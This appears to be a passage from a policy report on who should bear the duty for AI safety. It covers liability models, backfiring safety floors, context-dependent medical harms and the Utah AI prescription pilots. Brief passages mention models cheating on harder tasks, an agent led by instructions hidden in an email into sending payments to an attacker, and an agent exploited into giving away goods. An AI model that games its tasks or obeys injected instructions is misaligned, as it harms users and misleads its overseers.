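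| Neither sees the other act; cheaper party liable | 382 | 382 | 38% | 528 |
| Neither sees the other act; fines of 500 | 500 | 500 | 25% | 500 |
| Deployer sees; cheaper party liable | 293 | 586, if the developer has not acted | 29% | 457 |
| Deployer sees; fines of 500 for the developer and 1,000 for the deployer | 500 | 1,000, if the developer has not acted | 0% | 375 |

Under liability, a developer that moves first does less than before because it can count on the deployer to step in. The deployer does more because the developer's inaction suggests that the developer's costs are high, and therefore that the deployer is more likely than the developer to have to pay.

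Fines do better in both situations, but by only 28 when neither party can see the other act. Under liability, letting the deployer see what the developer has done saves 71. If both parties knew each other's costs and the cheaper one always acted, the average total would be 333, lower than under any rule in the table. These figures depend on the assumed spread of costs, but they suggest that disclosing safeguards and their costs could save more than changing the penalty.

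Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa expect parties to a contract to learn each other's costs, so they leave most such cases out of their analysis. A developer has a contract with a company that pays for its model, so the tragedy is a greater danger between the developer and strangers, such as people who download an open-weight model or a platform that carries the model's output.

### What a fine requires

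Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume an ideal regulator and enforcement that costs nothing. The regulator also has to know the spread of each party's costs to choose the fine. If it set both fines at the full 1,000 when neither party can see the other act, both would always take care and the harm would never occur, but the average total cost would be 1,000, twice as much as with fines of 500. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa note that such a rule may tempt policymakers, because fewer accidents are easier to see than lower costs.

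In the model, fines replace liability, and a developer that faced both might take too much care. The regulator must also be able to tell whether a company has taken care, because fining the wrong conduct will lead companies to take the wrong precautions. It can easily check whether a company installed a filter, but judging whether the company trained its model carefully enough is harder.

A court could instead make the cheaper party reimburse what the other spent on preventing the harm, which would not require a regulator. In the simultaneous version of the model, this works as well as fines, but courts would have to hear cases in which no accident happened and decide whether the precaution had prevented one. A contract could do the same with less trouble, for example by giving customers a credit for filters they add because the developer has not.

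The analysis also supports a rule that applies only to developers, under certain conditions. Suppose the developer's cost is never more than 500, while the deployer's still ranges up to 1,000. If neither can see the other act, the best rule is to make the developer take care every time, at an average cost of 250. The lawmaker does not need to know whose cost is lower in each case, as long as developers' costs are generally lower and one precaution is enough. If the precautions are complements, this argument fails however low the developer's cost is.

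### The loss left after everyone was careful

In the complements example, an expected loss of 10 remains after both parties have acted. Who bears that loss affects how much each party uses AI. A court can check whether a company supervised its AI agents properly, but it will find it harder to judge whether the company should have run 50 agents instead of 500. Economists call the number of agents the company's level of activity, as distinct from its level of care in supervising them. The party that bears the remaining loss has a reason to limit its activity, while the other has no legal reason to do so.

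Traditional negligence rules leave this loss with the victim, and strict liability puts it on the injurer. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) examines when the two should split it. Carbonara and colleagues argue that splitting the loss does not make people take less care, as an old objection held, if the law shares it only between parties who were both careful, because a party that was careless alone still pays everything. In the complements example, a careful deployer spends 20 and bears at most the remaining 10, for a total of no more than 30. If it skips its measure while the developer takes its own, it expects to pay 60, so it will take care however the 10 is divided.

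They find that splitting the loss equally is best when the two activities are equally risky and equally valuable. Sharing also helps when one activity is riskier but more valuable, as when a truck doing important work damages a private car although both drivers were careful. Making the truck's owner bear the whole loss would discourage valuable trips, and making the car's owner bear it would encourage risky ones. If one activity is both much riskier and less valuable, whoever carries it out should bear the whole loss. Their model has an injurer and a victim, so in AI it best fits harms that the deployer suffers, such as an agent deleting one of its files. They doubt that courts can measure all these factors, and suggest sharing the loss where no party stands out as the cheapest avoider.

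When each party's precautions work only if the other also takes precautions, there is reason to require care from both. But Carbonara and colleagues find that when combining two activities makes the risk much greater, it may be better to make one party bear all the loss that occurs even when both take care, so that it cuts back on its activity. Their example is a trail shared by cyclists and pedestrians. An agent that is good at moving money and a company that lets it do so unsupervised may be a similar combination. The developer and the company should then both take precautions, but the company alone might bear the remaining loss, so that it has a reason to keep payments under human control.

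Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a different rule for machines that people still operate or supervise. Careless operators and victims would pay for the accidents they cause, and the manufacturer would pay when both had been careful, because only the manufacturer can do the research that makes every later robot safer. In their simplified formula, research spending of r divides the expected loss by r. If the loss without research would be 10,000, a manufacturer that bears all of it spends 100 and leaves a loss of 100. A manufacturer that bears half spends about 71 and leaves a loss of about 141. When one party controls the research, sharing the loss therefore leads to less research and more harm. Guerra and colleagues also assume that better machines make human care less effective, so they treat the manufacturer's research and the operator's care as substitutes.

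### Which AI safeguards are which

Whether two AI safeguards are substitutes is a matter of judgement, because it depends on details that differ between products. A developer's filter and a deployer's filter look like substitutes if they screen the same outputs for the same banned material. Training private details out of a model and redacting them afterwards also look like substitutes. Two filters that miss different material are less perfect substitutes, so adding the second is worth more.

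Reporting failures and repairing them look like complements. A deployer's report prevents nothing if the developer never corrects the model, and the developer cannot correct a failure it has not heard about. Training an agent to ask permission before irreversible actions is likewise of little use unless the deployer has someone with the time and authority to refuse. Securing the model's weights and having deployers monitor its use are also complements, since deployers cannot monitor a stolen copy.

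For some pairs of safeguards, whether one can replace the other may depend on the task. Good training and a hardened workspace look like substitutes on standard tasks, but less so on harder ones, where Thaman found that well-trained models cheat more.

Finding out whether two safeguards are substitutes requires measuring the rate of harm with neither, with each alone, and with both. Gray Swan's comparison of models in the same scenarios does not show whether a better model makes a deployer's own precautions more or less useful.

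### When the cheapest party changes

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to several competing companies. Both the developer and the companies can pay for data to train the model to be safer. A company's own data helps only that company, but is more relevant to its work. The developer's data helps everyone, with diminishing effect. If the developer has n units of data and a company adds k, the company's total is

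k + n<sup>ρ</sup>,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's data carries over. Each company tops up the total to a target that suits its own costs, so anything the developer contributes replaces data that the company would have bought. Only the companies suffer directly from accidents. The developer benefits from safety through higher fees, and because it negotiates those fees with each company separately, it receives only part of what its work is worth.

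Suppose there are ten companies, ρ is one half, each company's target is 10, and the developer captures half the gain through flat subscription fees. If each unit of data costs everyone 1, then under Tsoy's formulas the developer holds 6.25 units, including one it starts with for free. These count as 2.5 for each company, which then adds 7.5. It would be cheapest for the developer to hold 25 units and each company to add 5. The companies still reach their target, but total spending is about 80 instead of 74 because the developer holds too little data.

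If the developer's data came to cost 2.5 times as much as the companies' data, the developer would buy none and the companies would do all the work. If the developer's data came to cost a quarter as much as the companies', the developer would do all the work. A cheaper method of generating training data could therefore move the whole job from one party to the other, even if the risk stayed the same. Tsoy's model assumes that the two kinds of data are substitutes by adding them together, so the result is not evidence that they are. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

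The choice of who bears the loss can change the cost of preventing it. In the robot model, the manufacturer does the research because it pays for the remaining accidents. An AI developer that bore the loss would likewise have a reason to look for cheaper safeguards, and deployers that bore it would have a reason to buy better monitoring tools. A party with higher costs when lawmakers make the comparison could therefore have the lower costs a few years after they give it the duty.

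## What happens when safety rules bind only one layer?

A safety rule for one company in the AI value chain can change how much the other companies spend on safety. Suppose a law sets a minimum standard for software that writes medical notes but puts no duty on the developers of the underlying models. The software's maker has to meet the standard regardless of how good the model it buys is. A developer that knows this may leave more of the safety work to its customer, and the notes get safer only if the customer's extra work improves safety by more than the developer's cutback reduces it.

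*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; later version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) uses game theory to show that a weak safety rule binding only the companies that adapt a model can make the product less safe than no rule at all, because the developer can reduce safety by more than the rule adds. In a Fast Company Middle East article, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but asks nothing of their suppliers. He argues that debates about which single party is best placed to prevent harm "miss the point", because a rule for one company changes what the others do. If he is right, finding the least-cost avoider is not enough to decide whom to regulate.

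### How the game works

The game has two players. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist (a downstream developer) adapts it for one field, such as medicine. They move in this order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to divide the revenue.
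3. The developer invests in the model or stays out.
4. The specialist improves the model and sells the product, or stays out. If either company stays out, both earn nothing.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models two companies that bargain over revenue and then invest in performance, one after the other. The 2025 game adds a regulator and a second quality, safety.

Leaving performance aside, let s<sub>0</sub> be the safety of the developer's model and s<sub>1</sub> the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety in the product brings in revenue of r, because customers will pay for it, and the developer receives a share δ of that revenue. The two companies earn

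developer: δrs<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>s<sub>0</sub>²

specialist: (1 − δ)rs<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>)²

where c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> measure how expensive safety work is for each. Because the costs are squared, every further unit of safety costs a company more than the last. The specialist pays only for what it adds to the model.

With no floor, the specialist keeps adding safety until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at (1 − δ)r/2c<sub>1</sub>. This amount does not depend on how safe the model was to begin with, so if the developer does less, the specialist does not make up the difference and the product ends up less safe.

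### A worked example

Let r, c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. The formulas then give these results:

| Floor | Safety of the model | Safety of the product | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
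| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each company contributes 0.25, which already puts the product above 0.49. Adding a floor of 0.49 for the specialist still changes what the developer can earn by investing nothing. Before the rule, it would have earned 0.125, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25. Now the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so the developer can invest nothing and still collect half the revenue from a product at 0.49. The specialist accepts this because earning 0.0049 is slightly better than earning nothing.

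Safety falls by only 0.01 here, but other floors can reduce it more. The developer gains by investing nothing whenever half the floor is more than 0.1875, so any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. The largest loss, a quarter of the product's safety, comes from a floor just above 0.375. Floors below 0.375 change nothing, and floors above 0.5 make the product safer.

A safety floor of 0.5 for the developer alone raises the product's safety to 0.75, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. The developer pays for the improvement, and the specialist shares the revenue from it. But a floor above about 0.68 makes the developer lose money and stay out, so no rule for the developer alone can raise the product's safety above about 0.93.

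A safety floor of 1 for the specialist alone gets the product to 1. The developer then invests just enough to keep the specialist from giving up, which leaves the specialist with no profit.

With floors for both companies, the product is as safe as when only the specialist has a floor, but the two companies spend 0.5 in total instead of about 0.59, because splitting the work equally avoids the most expensive units. Both also earn more than they did with no rule. They could not have reached this result by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would have earned most by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation in this case as a commitment device, because each company can invest more knowing that the other has to.

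### How general the result is

In the safety-only game, as long as each company gets part of the revenue, there is always some weak floor for the specialist that lowers safety, whatever the companies' costs. A weak floor is one no higher than the level the product would reach without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the full game. A floor slightly below the market's own level backfires if both companies would have invested in both performance and safety without it. They would have done so unless work on performance makes safety much more expensive, or the reverse. Floors can also backfire when both companies have them, but not when only the developer does.

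Renegotiating the companies' revenue shares does not always solve the problem. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue splits and tried three ways of choosing the split: maximising the companies' total earnings, the product of their earnings, or the earnings of whichever company earned less. Some floors backfired under all three. In the worked example with a floor of 0.49, total earnings are highest when the developer takes 87.75 percent of the revenue. The developer then does half the work instead of none, but the finished product still only reaches 0.49.

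### One developer, several industries

Laufer and colleagues also simulated one developer selling to three specialists, in healthcare, law and finance. Applying the same safety floor to all three specialists but not to the developer made all three products less safe than with no rule. A floor for the developer alone made all three slightly safer. Floors at both levels kept that improvement and also raised the safety of the least safe product.

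But legislators often regulate one industry at a time, and the formulas suggest that this creates a further problem. Suppose the developer in the worked example sells to two specialists, one in medicine and one in law, on the same terms. Its work now earns revenue from two products, so with no rule it invests 0.5 and both products reach 0.75. If a rule sets a floor of 0.74 for the medical product alone, the developer halves its investment. The medical product slips to 0.74, and the legal product, which the rule doesn't cover, falls to 0.50.

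A strong floor for medicine has the same side effect. If the medical product must reach 1, the developer cuts its investment from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the legal product drops to about 0.54. Patients gain 0.25, but the law firm's clients lose about 0.21. Also requiring the developer to invest at least 0.5, as it did before, keeps the medical product at 1 and returns the legal product to 0.75. A duty on developers could therefore be useful even where good rules for particular uses exist, because it protects people in industries those rules do not cover.

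### What the assumptions do

The game isolates one mechanism, and how far that mechanism operates in practice depends on how well several simplifying assumptions hold. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether legislators should choose audits, taxes, liability or something else.

The game treats safety as a single number, so a unit of the specialist's work can replace a unit of the developer's. When the work can't be substituted this way, the developer has much less room to free-ride. If a product is only as safe as the weaker of two parts, one built by each company, then with the same costs and revenue as before, each company builds its part to 0.25. A rule that binds only the specialist and sets a floor of 0.24 for the finished product changes nothing. A floor of 0.3 forces the developer to improve as well, because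 the specialist cannot repair the developer's part and has nothing to sell until that part reaches 0.3.

Laufer's example is closer to this case than to his model. In it, a company that builds software for summarising clinical notes has to handle clinical validation, human review and error monitoring, while the model's developer handles training and general evaluation. Laufer adds that the software company cannot easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the model. If so, it cannot easily make up for a developer that cuts back on safety, and the developer risks losing the sale. The danger that a rule binding only one layer will backfire is greatest for precautions that either company could take, such as filtering the same outputs.

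A second assumption is that the specialist can only add safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning a model for performance can make it less safe, especially when its weights are open. Ignoring this possibility may make a rule for the developer alone look better than it is. If adapting the model destroyed 80 percent of the safety built into it, each unit of safety required of the developer would add only 0.2 units to the finished product. A floor for the finished product would account for that loss, unlike a floor for the model.

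Enforcement is also perfect in the game, so a specialist either meets its floor or leaves the market. If a specialist might instead ignore the floor of 0.49 and add only its usual 0.25, a developer that free-rides by cutting its own investment risks sharing the revenue from a less safe product. It therefore cuts back less than it would under perfect enforcement, but it still gains by cutting back whenever the chance of compliance is above 8 percent. If the chance is 60 percent, the developer earns most by investing 0.10, and the product's safety averages about 0.43, compared with 0.49 under perfect enforcement and 0.50 with no rule. Patchy enforcement can therefore make the rule backfire more, and a regulator with thousands of specialists to inspect may well achieve only partial compliance.

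The most important assumption for policy is that the payoffs leave out harm to third parties. Companies in the game invest in safety only because customers pay for it. When customers would pay nothing, companies invest nothing unless a rule requires it, and Laufer and colleagues note that a rule then cannot backfire because there is no safety to lose. Customers have little reason to pay to prevent many of the harms that worry legislators. The buyer of a video generator, for example, gains little from protecting a woman whose face someone else puts in a fabricated video. For such a harm, even a modest minimum safety requirement for the companies that build video products should help, or at worst do nothing. The risk of backfiring applies to qualities that customers already demand, such as accuracy in a medical note.

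Which rule counts as good also depends on whether harm to people outside the two companies is included. In the worked example, floors of 0.5 and 1 give the companies the highest possible total earnings, so the industry would welcome them. If every unit of safety also spared strangers harm worth 1, the best level of safety would be 2, twice the level those floors reach. Each company would do half the work, and both would earn nothing.

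### Do other economic models agree?

In Tsoy's model of safety data, a minimum safety standard for either layer never makes the finished products less safe, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it can. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and not modelling competition and fee bargaining directly.

A more specific cause is how a downstream company reacts to a less safe model. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the company adds the same amount of safety as before, so the product ends up less safe. In Tsoy's model, it adds data until it reaches its own target. In the earlier example of ten companies with a target of 10 units, each would still reach 10 if the developer supplied less, so a floor of 9 gives the developer no new opportunity to supply less. In Tsoy's model, the developer also has a reason not to leave a gap, because it negotiates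 fees after investing, and customers that must spend more on safety will pay less for the model.

Different customers may fit different models. A hospital that insists on a fixed error rate behaves like the companies in Tsoy's model, while a start-up that spends a fixed sum on testing regardless of how good the AI model is behaves more like the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model. Neither model comes with data on how companies have responded.

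Tsoy's results are less favourable to rules for developers alone. In the example, a floor that raised the developer's holding to the cheapest level, 25 units, would save money, but no product would become safer. The developer's floor has to exceed 100 units before the products improve at all. These are the costs of raising every product from 10 to 12, if the developer stays in the market:

| Floor | Total spending |
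|---|---|
| 144 for the developer | 143 |
| 12 for each company | about 100 |
| 25 for the developer and 12 for each company | 94 |

Here too, floors for both layers reach a given level of safety at the lowest cost. But both models assume that the developer's work has diminishing returns. If one inexpensive correction to the AI model removed nearly all of a risk, a floor for the developer alone could be cheaper.

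Tsoy also finds that if a regulator transfers part of the companies' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees and nobody's investment in safety changes. Additional liability makes safety work more valuable, but it also makes AI less profitable, which gives everyone less reason to invest. Safety improves overall when investment can prevent most of the accidents that the companies would have to pay for.

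*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies a rule that binds only the user. An AI company designs a diagnostic model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, and a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation for one of those patients may have to pay. If the model is right 90 percent of the time for this group, and we ignore any cost or payment for using it, the doctor should consult it whenever she is less than 90 percent sure of the right treatment. But if the penalty for following a wrong recommendation is as large as the benefit of a correct treatment, it is worthwhile for her to consult the model only when she is less than 80 percent sure. When she is between 80 and 90 percent sure, a rule meant to protect these patients therefore discourages her from using a tool that would help them.

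As the penalty rises further, the doctor cuts her use of the product enough that the developer improves the model for the disadvantaged group, or makes it equally accurate for everyone. The doctor then uses it more again. As in the game of Laufer and colleagues, a weak downstream rule can do harm where a stronger one helps, but for a different reason. Here the doctor can stop using the product, so the developer has to respond to her liability instead of taking advantage of it.

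Luan and colleagues also find that a rule for the developer alone can do harm. If the law requires equal accuracy for both groups of patients, the developer may make the model much less accurate for the advantaged group and only slightly more accurate for the other. When doctors are also paid for using AI, they may use it when they should not, and both groups can end up worse off. Laufer and colleagues could not have found this because their game has only one kind of safety, which a floor for the developer can only raise.

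Two further models concern other kinds of regulation. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) examines competition policy and computing subsidies. It finds that pushing downstream companies to compete on price benefits consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. Lower prices reduce what a company earns from fine-tuning, so it may do less and sell a worse product. Computing subsidies help only when those costs are already low, while policies that make companies compete on quality always help. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar two-company game to legal exemptions for open-source models. The regulator's definition of "open-source" affects both what the developer releases and how much effort the specialist puts into fine-tuning it, although the specialist has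 no say in the release.

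## Which risks can a developer not see or fix?

In the economic models above, a developer can always increase safety by spending more. For some risks, spending more helps little, because the developer does not know the fact that separates a safe use from a harmful one, or because the thing that needs to change belongs to someone else.

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot, built on a general-purpose model, whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. For most adults the answer is yes, for a few days. But this patient takes a blood thinner, and the combination can cause serious bleeding, so an answer that helps other patients could injure her. This is a context-dependent harm, which people can recognise only if they know who uses an output, where and for what.

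### Why measures further upstream are blunter

Curl and Rozenshtein's guide for lawmakers is to act further downstream the more context it takes to recognise a harm. They concede that few harms can be recognised without context. A detailed discussion of virology can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, and a fabricated speech can be misinformation or satire depending on how it circulates.

Suppose 100 patients ask the ibuprofen question. For 95 of them, a yes is worth $10 each. For the five on blood thinners, it causes an expected $100 of harm each. A model that always says yes produces a net benefit of $450, and a model that always refuses produces nothing. If the clinic checks each patient's medicines first, it can say yes to the 95 and warn the five, for a benefit of $950 minus the cost of checking. Checking is therefore worth up to $5 per patient. If the expected harm were $300 each,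 always saying yes would do more harm than good, so the developer should train the model to refuse. Checking would then be worth up to $9.50 per patient, because without it the 95 who could safely be told yes would be refused.

In general, let p be the share of requests for which the answer is harmful, h the harm in each of those cases, and v the value of the answer in the others. Knowing the context is worth

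min(ph, (1 − p)v)

per request. This is close to zero when nearly every use is harmless or nearly every use is harmful, and in those cases the developer needs no help from anyone downstream.

The developer can train the model to ask what other medicines the patient takes. This gives the model some context if the user knows the answer and tells the truth, but someone planning misuse will lie. The question also takes a little of every other user's time.

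Moving further up the chain makes the problem worse, because each step forces more uses into a single decision. Suppose the same model also receives a batch of requests for which answering has a net value of −$200. The developer can have the model answer the painkiller questions and refuse the others, which yields $450. An official who controls only the chips has to allow both or block both, and the best available result is $250. If a and b are the net values of two uses, then

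max(a + b, 0) ≤ max(a, 0) + max(b, 0),

so one decision for both uses can never beat the best decision for each. The inequality leaves out the cost of deciding, which rises with the number of decisions, and that cost is the main argument for going upstream in the first place.

### Four parties and one painkiller

If the patient shares the chatbot's answer on a social network, at least four parties could prevent an injury:

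| Party | What it could do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ask about other medicines before recommending a painkiller | It has no access to the patient's records, and users of every other product get the extra question |
| Clinic | Connect the chatbot to the patient's list of medicines, or pass the question to a nurse | The list may be out of date, and nurses' time is expensive |
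| Social network | Label medical posts or limit their spread | It does not know which readers take blood thinners |
| Patient | Read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist | She may not know that her medicine is a blood thinner |

For this error, the clinic looks like the least-cost avoider because it already has the list. But if the model invents a drug interaction, the answer is wrong in every clinic, and the developer is probably the least-cost avoider. If the patient asks a general chatbot at home, no clinic is involved. "Medical advice" is therefore too broad a category to assign to one responsible party.

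In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2023) consider neither the developer nor the hospital quite the least-cost avoider, partly because both have trouble judging medical AI. Hospitals have trouble because the systems are complex and opaque. Developers have trouble because of "contextual bias", where the same system performs very differently from place to place.

*Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price 2026) traces these differences to patients, workplaces and changes over time. AI systems tend to do worse on people unlike those in their training data, and developers collect more of that data in wealthy teaching hospitals than in small rural ones. A small hospital may also lack the staff to follow up on a recommendation that a large one would act on the same day. Accuracy can also fall over time even if the system stays the same. When the coronavirus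 arrived in 2020, programs that predicted sepsis in hospital patients became much less accurate because the patients had changed.

A system that is equally accurate everywhere can still be useful in one hospital ward and useless in another. Suppose a sepsis alarm catches 80 percent of cases and sounds falsely for 10 percent of patients without sepsis. In a ward where 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it sounds 170 times, and 80 of those alarms are correct. In a ward where ten do, it sounds 107 times, and eight are correct. Nurses in the second ward will soon learn to ignore it. The developer can provide a setting that makes the alarm less sensitive, but someone in the hospital has to know how common sepsis is there, choose the setting and watch how the nurses respond.

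Most problems with AI devices that people report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are technical, but Price cites a study which found that problems of human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm a patient. Much of this evidence comes from specialised medical systems. A general-purpose model has more varied training data and may depend less on the particular hospital, but adopting one does not give a hospital more nurses.

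Price and Cohen would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within them, since hospitals can adapt and monitor the systems they use. But if a developer keeps secret the information a hospital needs to do this, Price and Cohen would shift the liability to the developer. Who can prevent the harm at the least cost then depends partly on what the developer has disclosed.

### A control that only a deployer can run

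Some precautions consist of people checking particular decisions, and these have to happen where the decisions are made. For example, in a Utah pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

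The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts twelve months and covers only the service the company described in its proposal. The state does not endorse the product, and a patient who is physically harmed can still seek a remedy under any law the agreement leaves in place.

Even if physicians recognise every serious error they see, this review can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one patient in 20 has a more than 99 percent chance of appearing among the first 100 patients, while the physician can still stop the prescription. A fault that affects one in 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of appearing among those patients, and a 39 percent chance of appearing among the first 500. If the first 500 cases contain no serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent.

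The short list makes up for some of this by limiting the damage from rare errors, while review catches the common ones. The wrong acne cream will usually do no worse than irritate the skin, although a few are unsuitable in pregnancy, so their safety again depends on facts about the patient. The developer of a general-purpose model could not impose such a list without stopping the model from discussing other medicines with everyone else. It also could not approve each prescription, because that requires a licensed physician who can see the individual case.

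Utah's earlier pilot relies on similar controls but covers far more drugs. It lets another company's AI system, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 percent of the rest. At that rate, any single error has about a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed, and a recurring fault must occur seven times before a physician is more likely than not to have seen it.

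For many drugs, some of those seven patients could be seriously harmed. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that a renewal often needs individual judgement about overdue laboratory tests, new side effects or newly started medicines. A better model would still have to obtain these facts about the patient.

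Deployers also control the records that show what went wrong. If a patient's acne gets worse, the AI may have chosen a poor treatment, the patient may not have used the cream, or the disease may have taken its course. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026) finds that making the AI side pay for its own errors works well if the medical record can separate these causes. If the record is too coarse, the same payment also insures patients against the results of not following instructions. A developer cannot add the missing information to the record by training the model further.

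### What an agent acquires after training

The gap between what a developer tests and what a deployer runs is wider for agents, because much of an agent's risk comes from what someone adds after the model is finished. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. With improved models and tools, and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

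The story does not show which difference mattered. The newspaper's staff may have tried harder to exploit the agent. But that is also a problem for the developer, because a good result in one office gave Anthropic little evidence of how the agent would perform in the next.

Some risks also come from the combination of tools a deployer gives an agent. An agent that can read email and send payments may send money to an attacker who has hidden instructions in a message. Without the payment tool, the agent may give a wrong summary instead, and an agent that can send payments but reads nothing from strangers gives the attacker no way in. Twenty optional tools allow more than a million combinations, so the developer can test only a small fraction of them. A deployer has to test only the combination it uses, and can often remove the risk by withdrawing a permission.

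An agent's instructions can also be incomplete. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not say which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for approval, or whether it may delegate work to another agent. A developer can train a model to ask when it is unsure, but cannot know how much authority a particular user meant to give. Kolt draws on the economics of employers and their agents, and doubts that monitoring, the usual remedy, will work well when AI agents act at great speed and scale.

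When agents deal with one another, each can behave as intended and still produce an absurd result together. Suppose one shop's agent prices an item 1 percent below a rival's price, while the rival's agent charges 10 percent more than the first shop because the rival plans to buy the item there and resell it. Each round of updates raises both prices by 8.9 percent, so after 30 rounds they are about 13 times as high. If the two agents ran on models from different developers, each developer could test its own model thoroughly and never see this happen. Either shop could prevent it by setting a maximum price.

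Gardhouse and colleagues conclude from problems like these that rules focused on individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise only when people use agents in real settings.

### A blind spot between the model and the system

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) finds a similar gap in the EU's AI Act. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds an interface and whatever else it needs to do a job. The Act places extensive duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public safety, rights or society. According to Carey, a system that uses such a model is subject to little more than transparency duties unless its purpose falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. He calls this a regulatory blind spot because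 the model's risk reaches people through systems.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model. Carey points out that a model below this threshold could be dangerous inside critical infrastructure, while one above it might pose no systemic risk.

Carey goes too far in claiming that any system built on a systemically risky model must carry the same risk. A spelling checker that can only return corrected text does not endanger the power grid just because it runs on a very capable model. The system around a model can reduce its risk as well as increase it. A rule that imposed the full set of duties on every such system would be as blunt as the model-level rule he criticises. Carey himself warns that more duties downstream could overburden small companies and spread risk management across too many parties.

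He argues from the text of the law rather than from a record of missed accidents, so he can show where a harm could escape attention but not how often that happens.

### The case for regulating uses

Some critics conclude from this that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI and not the models themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. For example, writing a phishing email takes the same ability as writing a marketing email, and the sender's purpose and the link inside make the phishing email a crime. On this view, testing a model on its own cannot establish whether it is safe.

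An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes hazards, which might lead to harm, from the harms themselves. Making each component less hazardous does not necessarily make people safer. The essay compares this to Hurricane Katrina. After a levee broke, the response included a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay also cites reports that safety training becomes less effective during long conversations with chatbots, so a model that passes a test of short exchanges may fail a lonely user after several hours.

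The essay proposes that deployers assess the risks of their own uses, but not society-wide risks, and that outside experts help, because neither developers nor deployers know enough about the harms. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, also prefers use-specific rules, but for a different reason. She argues that nobody can manage the risk of unforeseeable outcomes in advance, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns.

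BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and IBM, has taken a related position since 2023, arguing that developers and deployers should have different duties, matched to what each knows and controls. That fits the ibuprofen example well. It also suits companies that sell models, because the more a law treats safety as a matter of use, the more of the cost falls on their customers. Companies that build on other people's models have the opposite interest. The effect of such proposals depends on how they define the developer's role. A definition that stopped at training would leave out cheap and useful work, such as reporting how well a system performs for different groups of patients.

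### What developers can still do

A model's properties sometimes settle whether it is safe, so the claim that safety is not a property of a model is too strong if it means they never do. Sexual images of children, for example, are objectionable whatever the user's purpose. But the Knight essay observes that even there, the established response relies on several institutions that share infrastructure and expertise, not on one kind of company acting alone.

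In practice, many deployers lack the access and skill to carry out use-based rules. Price cites a study of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Fewer than a third came with results for each sex, and under a quarter with results by age. A hospital with mostly elderly patients often cannot tell from the published information whether a device will suit them.

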